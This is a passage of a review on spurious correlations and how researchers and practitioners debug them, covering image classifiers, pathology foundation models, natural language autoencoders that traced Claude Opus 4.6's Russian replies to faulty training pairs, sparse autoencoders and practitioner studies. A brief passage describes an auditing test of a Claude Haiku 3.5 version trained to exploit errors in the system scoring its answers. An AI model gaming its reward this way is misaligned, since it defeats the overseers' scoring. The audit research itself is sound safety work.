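| PatchCore, a deep network | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With squared differences, the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the pictures had improved. The noise had added to every picture's distance, so removing it lowered all the scores and let defective products pass. A new threshold might have caught some of these defects, but the researchers do not report trying one.

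### How far the learning method is to blame

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these faults arise less from the data than from the biases of the model and its learning algorithm. In their account, captions often mention a brand or a person, so text and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, and they can do this using a person in the centre. A model can do either task without representing the fish well.

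The three versions of D2Neighbors give the clearest evidence that the shortcut comes from the model. They used the same training pictures and differed only in the distance formula, yet their scores fell by 19, 12 and 8 points with the new resizing. Higher powers in the formula give more weight to a large difference in one place, such as a crack, than to small differences everywhere. Comparing SimCLR and Barlow Twins with the supervised network also separates the effect of the method from that of the data fairly well, since all three are usually trained on ImageNet pictures. CLIP was trained on different pictures, so its response to logos could come from its data as well as its method.

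CLIP's sensitivity to text was useful to a classifier only because garbage trucks in the data carried logos more often than other trucks did. The experiments show that the learning method affects which cues a later classifier can easily use, but they don't show that the method matters more than the data, because the researchers never varied the pretraining pictures while keeping the method fixed.

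The researchers repaired some of the faults without new pictures. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the five feature maps (sets of activations) that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. Removing 20 maps instead lowered both figures to 81.2%. Blurring restored the anomaly detectors. The researchers report no such repair for PubMedCLIP or the fish classifiers, and both successful repairs depended on knowing what to remove.

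### Bird feeders classified as hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about supervised ImageNet classifiers in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They looked for *harmful* spurious features, meaning features that can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent.

Their method splits the score for class k into components:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

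The components come from a principal component analysis of the network's last-layer activations, weighted by their importance for the class. This analysis finds the main ways in which the class's training images vary. For each component, a computer then alters a plain grey image to make αₗ as large as possible. If the resulting image shows an object other than the class and the network confidently assigns it to the class, the component is suspect. Altering the image this way requires a network trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise.

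One component for "hummingbird" produced an image of a bird feeder without a bird. Feeders were clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. The researchers then found real photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, and four networks labelled them "hummingbird". Some of the photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

A researcher checked ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person reviewed the suspicious ones. They agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes. These included graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus plants for "koala".

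Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the training set, mainly because networks of different designs made the same ones. The networks agreed partly because the researchers kept only pictures that several of them got wrong. Comparing networks trained on different data gives better evidence. The researchers tested networks first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that has a separate class for bird feeders. They measured how well each network's score separated real members of a class from pictures showing only the spurious feature. The average AUC for ConvNeXt-L was 0.803 after training on ordinary ImageNet alone and 0.910 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k. For ViT-B, it rose from 0.850 to 0.917.

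Their repair, SpuFix, deletes the positive contribution of each harmful component. It raised the average AUC of the network used in the search from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The faults SpuFix corrects seem to come from the data, yet it needs neither new data nor retraining. The success of Kauffmann and colleagues' repairs is therefore not evidence that the learning method caused the faults they corrected.

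### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology foundation models learn from microscope images of tissue, and hospitals differ in how they cut, stain and scan that tissue. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain that training without labels rewards a model for representing any structure that recurs in the images. These structures include stains and scanner traces, which recur as reliably as tumours.

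de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared the two influences by looking at the 50 images most similar to each image:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, R is 0.75. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1. A linear classifier using another model, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. When a classifier that copies the labels of similar images chose the wrong cancer type, the closest image behind the error came from the patient's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

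Later models still have this problem. In June 2026, BIFOLD reported a test of 20 pathology models, all of which encoded which hospital a tissue sample came from. One system classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the system associated with healthy tissue.

A model can pick up the hospital signature without pathology training. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs, and could identify the hospital from DINOv2's representation of an image with 91% balanced accuracy, compared with 91% to 100% for the 20 pathology models. They also measured whether an image lay closer to the same kind of tissue from another hospital or to different tissue from the same hospital. DINOv2 did better on this measure than 11 of the pathology models, so specialised training can strengthen the hospital signature relative to the tissue.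 The pathology models differed in both data and method, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

#### Effects on later diagnoses

A hospital signature becomes a shortcut only when it predicts the label in a later task. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) varied the link between hospital and diagnosis while keeping the six foundation models and the size of the training sets fixed. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if hospital and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 if the hospital determines the diagnosis. For example, V is 0.5 if one of two hospitals supplies 75 of 100 malignant slides and 25 of 100 benign ones. V was always 0 in the test slides.

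Accuracy generally fell as V in the training data rose, so developers can reduce the harm by balancing their own data even if they cannot change the foundation model. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals, lowered the average accuracy over all values of V in 34 of 48 set-ups, possibly because it also removed information about the disease.

Predictions can also depend on the scanner when nobody has deliberately introduced such a link. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) used the representations of eight foundation models to train models that predict survival after bowel cancer. They tested the trained models on 2,875 patients, using slides from two laboratories and five scanners. Two slides of the same patient received the same classification about 80% of the time with the least consistent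 foundation model, Hibou-L, and 90% to 93% with six of the others. Some disagreement may reflect real differences in the tissue, because the laboratories used different sections of the tumour.

The researchers then penalised the later models for giving different results on scans of the same tissue. Agreement rose above 95% for six of the eight foundation models, and accuracy stayed similar or improved. In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC with Virchow2 rose from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement rose from 83% to 97%. This fix requires scanning the training slides on several machines, but it doesn't require new patients or changes to the foundation model.

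Developers can also correct the foundation model itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training ten models further raised their average score on a newer version of the robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved performance on later tasks. Some models may need less correction for particular diseases. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that three foundation models performed fairly well with new stains and scanners, especially after training that included a few slides with varied stains.

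A stable AUC can hide a scanner effect, as it partly hid the effect of ink on the skin-lesion classifier. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes that rescanning slides leaves the AUC of cell classifiers largely unchanged but shifts their predicted probabilities. If the decision threshold is fixed, the share of dividing cells that a classifier detects then depends on the scanner.

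## Language models: Russian replies to English prompts and cues in text classifiers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. In one example from the system card, the report Anthropic published with the release, a user in distress wrote that it was 3 AM, they could not sleep, and they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. The model replied in Russian.

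*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) traces a language model's Russian replies to English prompts back to a fault in the training data. The paper explains the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes a language model's internal state in ordinary sentences. Using an NLA, the investigators found signs of Russian several words before "vodka", an obvious possible cause of the Russian reply.

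### Turning an activation into text and back

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use to work out what comes next. An NLA consists of two more language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The *verbalizer* V receives a single activation h and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* R receives only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average squared error

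L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so nobody has to supply a correct description. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

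Reinforcement learning then made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor could turn into a close match for the original activations. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from where it started. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbalizer receives one activation without the prompt, so if it mentions Russian, the mention must be based on the activation or be a guess.

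### From the word "next" to the faulty pairs

In the example, the user's message opens with the mother sleeping in the next room. The explanation at "next", the sixth word, was that "the text opens with Russian". The explanation at "sitting" included the phrase "broken English, likely translated from Russian". Both words come before the mention of vodka.

The researchers checked this in three ways. A sparse autoencoder, a different tool for reading activations, had a feature for Russia that also became active at "next". When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also ran the NLA on five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the explanations for language names. The language of the eventual reply appeared long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed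 near zero. Random mentions of foreign languages would not produce this pattern.

Because the language often appeared before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected the fine-tuning data, which pair prompts with the replies the model should learn to give. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the reply in Russian, the model would have to guess the user's original language from traces left in the translation. The researchers later found training pairs of this kind.

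The reply serves as the label in these pairs, and it was in the wrong language. As a result, faint signs of a user's native language were correlated with the language of the reply. This correlation was spurious, since people who write in English normally want an answer in English, but the early versions of the model apparently used the correlation as a shortcut.

The data matched a specific prediction, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the training data caused the replies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the faulty pairs caused them, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that the pairs corroborated their hypothesis. They do not report how many faulty pairs there were, whether these covered all five languages, or whether correcting them stopped the behaviour. Training two copies of the model from the same starting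 point, one with the faulty pairs and one without, would show whether the pairs caused the replies.

The researchers also had a way to test whether the Russian in the activations produced the Russian reply, which they used in another case where the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, passed the old and new explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts. They report no such edit for the language switching.

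A simpler method, running a language-identification program on the fine-tuning data, might have found the same pairs. It would list every English prompt with a foreign reply, including legitimate translation requests, but it needs no access to the model. The NLA gave the researchers a reason to look for such pairs, although the Russian replies alone might have been enough.

In the paper's second training-data case, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated the right answer to a mathematics problem, such as 24, and then repeatedly wrote a wrong one, such as 48. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to investigate. They report that the NLA's explanations helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

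### Invented details in the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text. For a couplet about a carrot, one explanation quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read explanations for repeated themes and look for independent confirmation. They could check only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown.

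*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs Anthropic had released for other companies' open models. One language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. In another test, it received only the explanation and had to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, or pick the true continuation from ten candidates. The table gives percentages.

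| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 79.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 84.7 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 85.7 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 82.7 | 99.0 |

More than three-quarters of the claims had no support in the text, yet the explanations contained enough information to pick out the right continuation almost every time. Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs for three models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

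Deleting every claim that the text does not support can remove useful ones. For example, the statement that the user's message was probably translated from Russian led to the discovery of the faulty data, even though nothing in the prompt indicates this.

A description can be false and still allow good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is possible because the description only needs enough information to identify the activation. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Danish" whenever an activation represents Russian. The reconstructor could learn to treat "Danish" as a code for Russian, and the score would be perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, which is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase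 would keep the word "Danish", so this test would miss the error. Initial training on real summaries makes such an error less likely, and the separate evidence from the sparse autoencoder makes it an unlikely explanation of the Russian case.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in an explanation separately, on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

### Selected cases and one success rate

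Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report how often an NLA leads investigators to the right fault in the training data. They present the language switching and the wrong mathematics answers as selected cases, and do not count the investigations in which the explanations were unhelpful or pointed to the wrong data.

They do give a success rate for a related task, in which a language model acting as an auditor had to find the common cause of another model's odd habits. The other model was a version of an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, that researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers. It had learned about these errors from invented research documents and showed dozens of odd habits as a result, such as adding chocolate to recipes. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic.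 Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

The NLA clearly helped, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had also trained the NLA on the layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer described individual habits but not their common cause. Somebody investigating an unfamiliar fault would not know which layer to choose. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA did not help.

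### Sparse autoencoders and a gender cue in biographies

The sparse autoencoder that confirmed the Russian finding describes an activation with a fixed set of features instead of free text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction that stands for one feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in this activation. The term b is the same for every activation, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises this error, and it also penalises the sum of the strengths so that only a few features are active at once. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation.

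Suppose an activation has two numbers. A feature for female pronouns points along (1, 0), and a feature for nursing points along (0.6, 0.8). If their strengths are 2 and 5, the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). The first number mixes gender with occupation, so deleting it would damage both. Setting the pronoun feature to zero leaves only the nursing part, (3, 4).

Marks and colleagues used this property in a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as the occupation did. The method has four steps:

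1. Estimate how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would change if each feature were zero. The researchers used integrated gradients for this, because testing every feature separately would take too long. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. Read passages from a general text collection in which each feature is most active, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the occupation. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
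3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still at zero.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives percentages. The middle column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, and 50% means that the output contained no information about gender.

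| Classifier | Correct occupation | Match with gender | Worst group, correct occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first row implies that the original classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining came within three percentage points of the classifier trained on balanced data, although its training data included no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts, did worse.

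Choosing features by human judgement also gave better results for the worst group than choosing the same number automatically. The automatic method used the gender labels to find the features most responsible for predicting gender. However, the researchers had planted the gender cue themselves, so they knew what an irrelevant feature might look like. The experiment does not show that someone without this knowledge would make the same 55 decisions. It also lacks a simple comparison with a classifier trained on biographies without names and pronouns.

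A feature can be hard to interpret if its only examples come from biased data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that when profession and gender always occur together, a feature may appear to represent either one, and an intervention based on it may fail on other data. Marks and colleagues reduced this problem by interpreting the features using examples from general text and testing the repaired classifier on balanced groups. A cue could still remain in ε(x), the part of the activations that the features don't capture, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

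Later papers report better results on the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used a more specialised autoencoder and reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for SHIFT. But it chose features using labelled balanced data, and the 76.0% appears to be the original result based on human judgement, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gain. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selects features with a sparse linear classifier and roughly matches SHIFT with fewer features and less computing time.

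### Dataset faults that simpler probes also find

The biography experiment did not compare sparse autoencoders with the simplest way of reading activations, training a small classifier, called a *probe*, directly on them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) made this comparison on 113 text datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Probes that used autoencoder features beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets. They gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

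The autoencoder did help the researchers find faults in two of the datasets. In one, a collection of human and AI-generated texts, a single feature separated the AI texts from the human ones with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last character of each text and found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. A probe could use this difference to classify the texts without learning anything about how AI writes.

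The second was CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers then asked three large language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. This probably overstates the true error rate, since native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

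Logistic regression, a simpler probe, also revealed the faults that the sparse autoencoder found in these two datasets. When the researchers applied the logistic regression probe for AI writing to millions of tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The one for CoLA picked out mislabelled sentences.

The autoencoder may still have made the faults easier to notice. Kantamneni and colleagues found both with the autoencoder first and turned to ordinary probes once they knew what to look for. An ordinary probe also gives one combined score, while an autoencoder can list several separate features. On the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, the single autoencoder feature matched the language models' corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did, probably because a classifier with one input has little capacity to learn the wrong labels.

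The descriptions that people or programs give to features can also mislead. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it responded to the English words rather than the idea. A developer who relied on the description would have expected it to work in both languages.

### Finding cues in the data and testing them on the model

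Ravuru and Srivastava's method in *UNMASK* (2026) looks for cues in the data, as G-AUDIT does, and then tests each cue on a trained model. They applied it to MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" suggest a contradiction.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains a negation. The method runs each piece of code on 5,000 examples and computes an odds ratio. Suppose 300 of 1,000 contradictory pairs and 260 of 2,000 other pairs contain a negation. The odds ratio is (300/700) / (260/1,740) = 2.9, so the odds of finding a negation are almost three times as high in contradictory pairs. The link between the pattern and the label also has to hold in a separate part of the data. Ravuru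 and Srivastava kept ten of the 625 proposed patterns.

To test whether a model uses a cue, another language model rewrites examples so that the cue disappears and the relation between the sentences stays the same. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and a third language model checks the meaning. The effect of the cue is

Δp = p(label | rewritten pair) − p(label | original pair)

for the label that the cue suggests. If a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.80 before the rewrite and 0.72 after it, Δp is −8 percentage points. The method concludes that the model uses the cue if the average drop exceeds 3 points and is statistically significant.

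The researchers tested two widely used but old language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on MultiNLI. The table shows six of the ten cues, and its Δp values seem to be for BERT.

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Δp, points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
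| Negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa six, although the researchers had trained both on the same sentence pairs.

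The last row is poor evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in its training data, though the conclusion is true in general. The average drop of 7.4 points is nearly as large as the drop for negation, which passed the test. The cue occurs in only about 1% of contradictory pairs, so there may have been too few examples to reach statistical significance.

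#### Cues that belong to the task

On two collections of film reviews, the method found strong links between the label and words such as "worst" or "superb", but the causal test found that BERT used none of the 13 cues it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, because such words are part of what the task measures. However, a rewritten review had to remain as negative as before, so the rewrite would often replace one negative word with another. The stable predictions therefore show that BERT did not depend on the particular words in the list, but it may still have relied on words of praise and criticism in general.

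The third task was to detect toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. Six of the ten cues were mentions of groups, such as religions or ethnicities, and both models used all ten when the rewrites could remove several cues together. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points in BERT. Insults are a reasonable sign of a toxic comment, unlike mentions of a religion, but the method treats both as spurious, so a person still has to decide which cues the model should ignore.

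The rewrites were fairly reliable, with 94 of the 100 checked keeping the original label. But when a text contained several cues, the method often removed them all at once, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one cue.

#### Repairs without group labels

The same pieces of code can divide the training data into groups. For CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups with DFR, the last-layer retraining method that Delzer and Bender also tested. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. RoBERTa's rose from 55.7% to 72.1%.

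With this repair method, BERT scored 68.2% when the cues were single words linked to the label, found using the same statistical checks. That was about four points lower than with the language model's more complex patterns. With another repair method, the word-based groups did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%, so the language model's advantage depends on how a developer uses the cues.

For MultiNLI, the researchers tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat rules based on shared words. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. RoBERTa had less to gain because it already depended less on shared words.

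UNMASK can find only cues that someone can write as a rule about the text, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot find cues based on topic or style. A rule could easily detect an English prompt paired with a Russian reply, but it would be much harder to write one for the faint traces of translation that apparently led Opus 4.6 to answer in Russian.

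## How practitioners use explanations to debug models

Most of the investigators so far were researchers, who could spend months on one model and had often planted the fault themselves. Engineers who maintain a company's models seldom have that much time, and they don't know in advance whether there is a fault to find. The evidence on how they use explanations comes from interviews, surveys and a few studies in which researchers watched them work.

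### Explanations inside companies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 30 people at roughly 20 organisations that used explanations of individual predictions. About half of the organisations were companies and the rest were academic or non-profit. The study also drew on about 20 interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools.

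The main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models, not the people the predictions affected. These engineers mostly used feature attribution, especially Shapley values, to check before release whether a model relied on the features a person would expect. Data scientists without such tools also wanted help with debugging, and struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs and what data to collect next.

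One company detected drivers' facial expressions from video. On very small datasets, heat maps helped its engineers work out which scenes caused false alarms in the smile detector, and why. The company also found that its raised-cheek detector focused on the mouth, which the engineers could recognise as a fault because they knew where the cheeks were. People raise their cheeks when they smile, and both detectors were trained on the same videos with different labels.

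They could not repeat the check across 100 million frames. Averaging the heat maps was useless because the same pixel may show a cheek in one frame and a window in the next. The company considered clustering the maps, much as SpRAy does, but people would still have had to label each cluster.

An insurer used influence functions to find the past drivers who had most affected a customer's predicted risk. The calculation was slow, and many of the drivers it returned were outliers who influenced the prediction for every customer. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for tracing predictions to training examples, but only one had deployed them.

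Bhatt and colleagues conclude that simple gradient-based methods can detect spurious correlations. The cheek detector is a plausible example, but they don't report hiding the mouth or retraining the model to check. They also found that organisations generally relied on domain experts to judge whether an explanation was good. To those experts, a suppressor variable would look like a fault even though the model's accuracy depends on it.

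Later interviews describe similar habits. Developers interviewed for *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) collected "bad cases", such as irrelevant search results, and used explanations to look for their causes. A computer-vision practitioner interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) complained that nobody could tell whether a few bad heat maps showed a real pattern or noise. According to *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), many practitioners still inspect failures by hand, and some rely on logs and print statements.

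*Position* (2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. When they described a recent project, 52.9% named debugging as a goal and 58.8% named understanding patterns in the data. Because the survey included only people who had used explanations, it does not show how common debugging with explanations is in the profession.

### A spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists to identify common problems in their work, then tested whether 11 others at a large technology company could find such problems. Each participant received a dataset, a trained model and one of two explanation tools. Six had a generalized additive model, which is readable by design, and five had SHAP charts of a less readable model. The models predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned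 more than $50,000 a year.

| Problem | Form it took in the study | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate values | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90 or more | 3 of 11 |
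| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples for debugging | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, but the last two rows, which cover problems in the questions, raise that figure. Participants noticed the first four problems, which were in the data, in 11 of 44 cases (25%). The scoring was also generous, because any expression of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests counted as noticing a problem.

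The filled-in ages created a spurious correlation between being 38 and having a high income, which appeared as a spike at that age in the model's predictions. One participant saw the spike, could not explain it, and still decided it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the dataset, found the same pattern, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test was certain to match the chart because both used the same faulty data. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

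Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

Depending on the type of chart, only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant. About half did not understand it at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Even so, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a high rating for readiness to deploy, while 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating.

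The paper does not report how many people approved the model after misreading a chart. For charts of single predictions, 54.6% did not understand the axis. In the deployment ratings, 67.5% approved the model. If both figures cover the same people, at least 22% misunderstood the axis and approved the model, because the two percentages add up to 22.1 points more than 100%.

People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their deployment ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. Unlike the study of 200 people who rated dog-breed models, the survey had no group without charts, so it can't show whether charts made people more willing to deploy a faulty model. Participants with more machine-learning experience gave lower deployment ratings. Participants with the additive model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP.

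### Faults in a bird classifier

Practitioners did better in a study that gave them more kinds of explanation. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners examine a classifier for ten bird species. Six had little or no experience with computer vision, and seven had at least four years of it. Each had an hour to decide whether the classifier was ready for use and, if not, what to fix.

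The researchers had chosen the training pictures to create faults in the network. Every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The pine grosbeaks were mostly red males, so the network had not learned to recognise the yellow females. Some faults caused visible errors, while others were hidden because the test pictures contained the same cues as the training pictures. For example, the network recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them and usually got them right.

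Participants could look at SmoothGrad heat maps, a table of which species the network confused, and a list of the features it used for each species. To make the list, crowd workers named what the heat maps highlighted, such as "cactus" or "red crown", and a program counted how often each feature appeared with each prediction.

Participants earned one point for identifying a fault and proposing a suitable repair, or half a point for identifying the fault alone. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7. Balayn and colleagues describe two-thirds of the participants as successful. Their plots exclude three experienced participants who scored below two, because these people did not want to debug by inspecting features or were looking for another kind of problem. If the 3.5 average also excludes them, the average for all 18 participants would be at most about 3.2.

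The researchers let each participant explore freely and then raised four specific failures for discussion, so these scores don't measure how often participants would succeed unaided. Most participants did not think of hidden faults until prompted, although some came across one while investigating a visible error. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and nobody retrained the classifier to test the proposed repairs.

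The explanations helped some people find under-represented birds. Five participants suggested adding more classes, for instance by separating male and female pine grosbeaks. They could do this because they saw the pictures, the errors and the feature list side by side. Less experienced participants tended to dismiss rare errors as not worth fixing, which is risky if an error is rare only because the test data contain few such birds.

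Some diagnoses were wrong. One participant decided from a few pictures that the network relied too much on colour for most species, then looked at more pictures only to confirm this view. Others assumed that the network had used sensible features whenever its answer was right and irrelevant ones whenever it was wrong. Several proposed a fix after seeing very few pictures and never checked it on more.

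### Explanations that contradict each other

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results can conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a rejected loan for which one method indicated that a bankruptcy had contributed to the rejection and another indicated that it had made rejection less likely.

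The data scientists did not expect the scores themselves to match, but they did expect the same features at the top. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured *feature agreement*, the overlap between the k most important features in explanations A and B:

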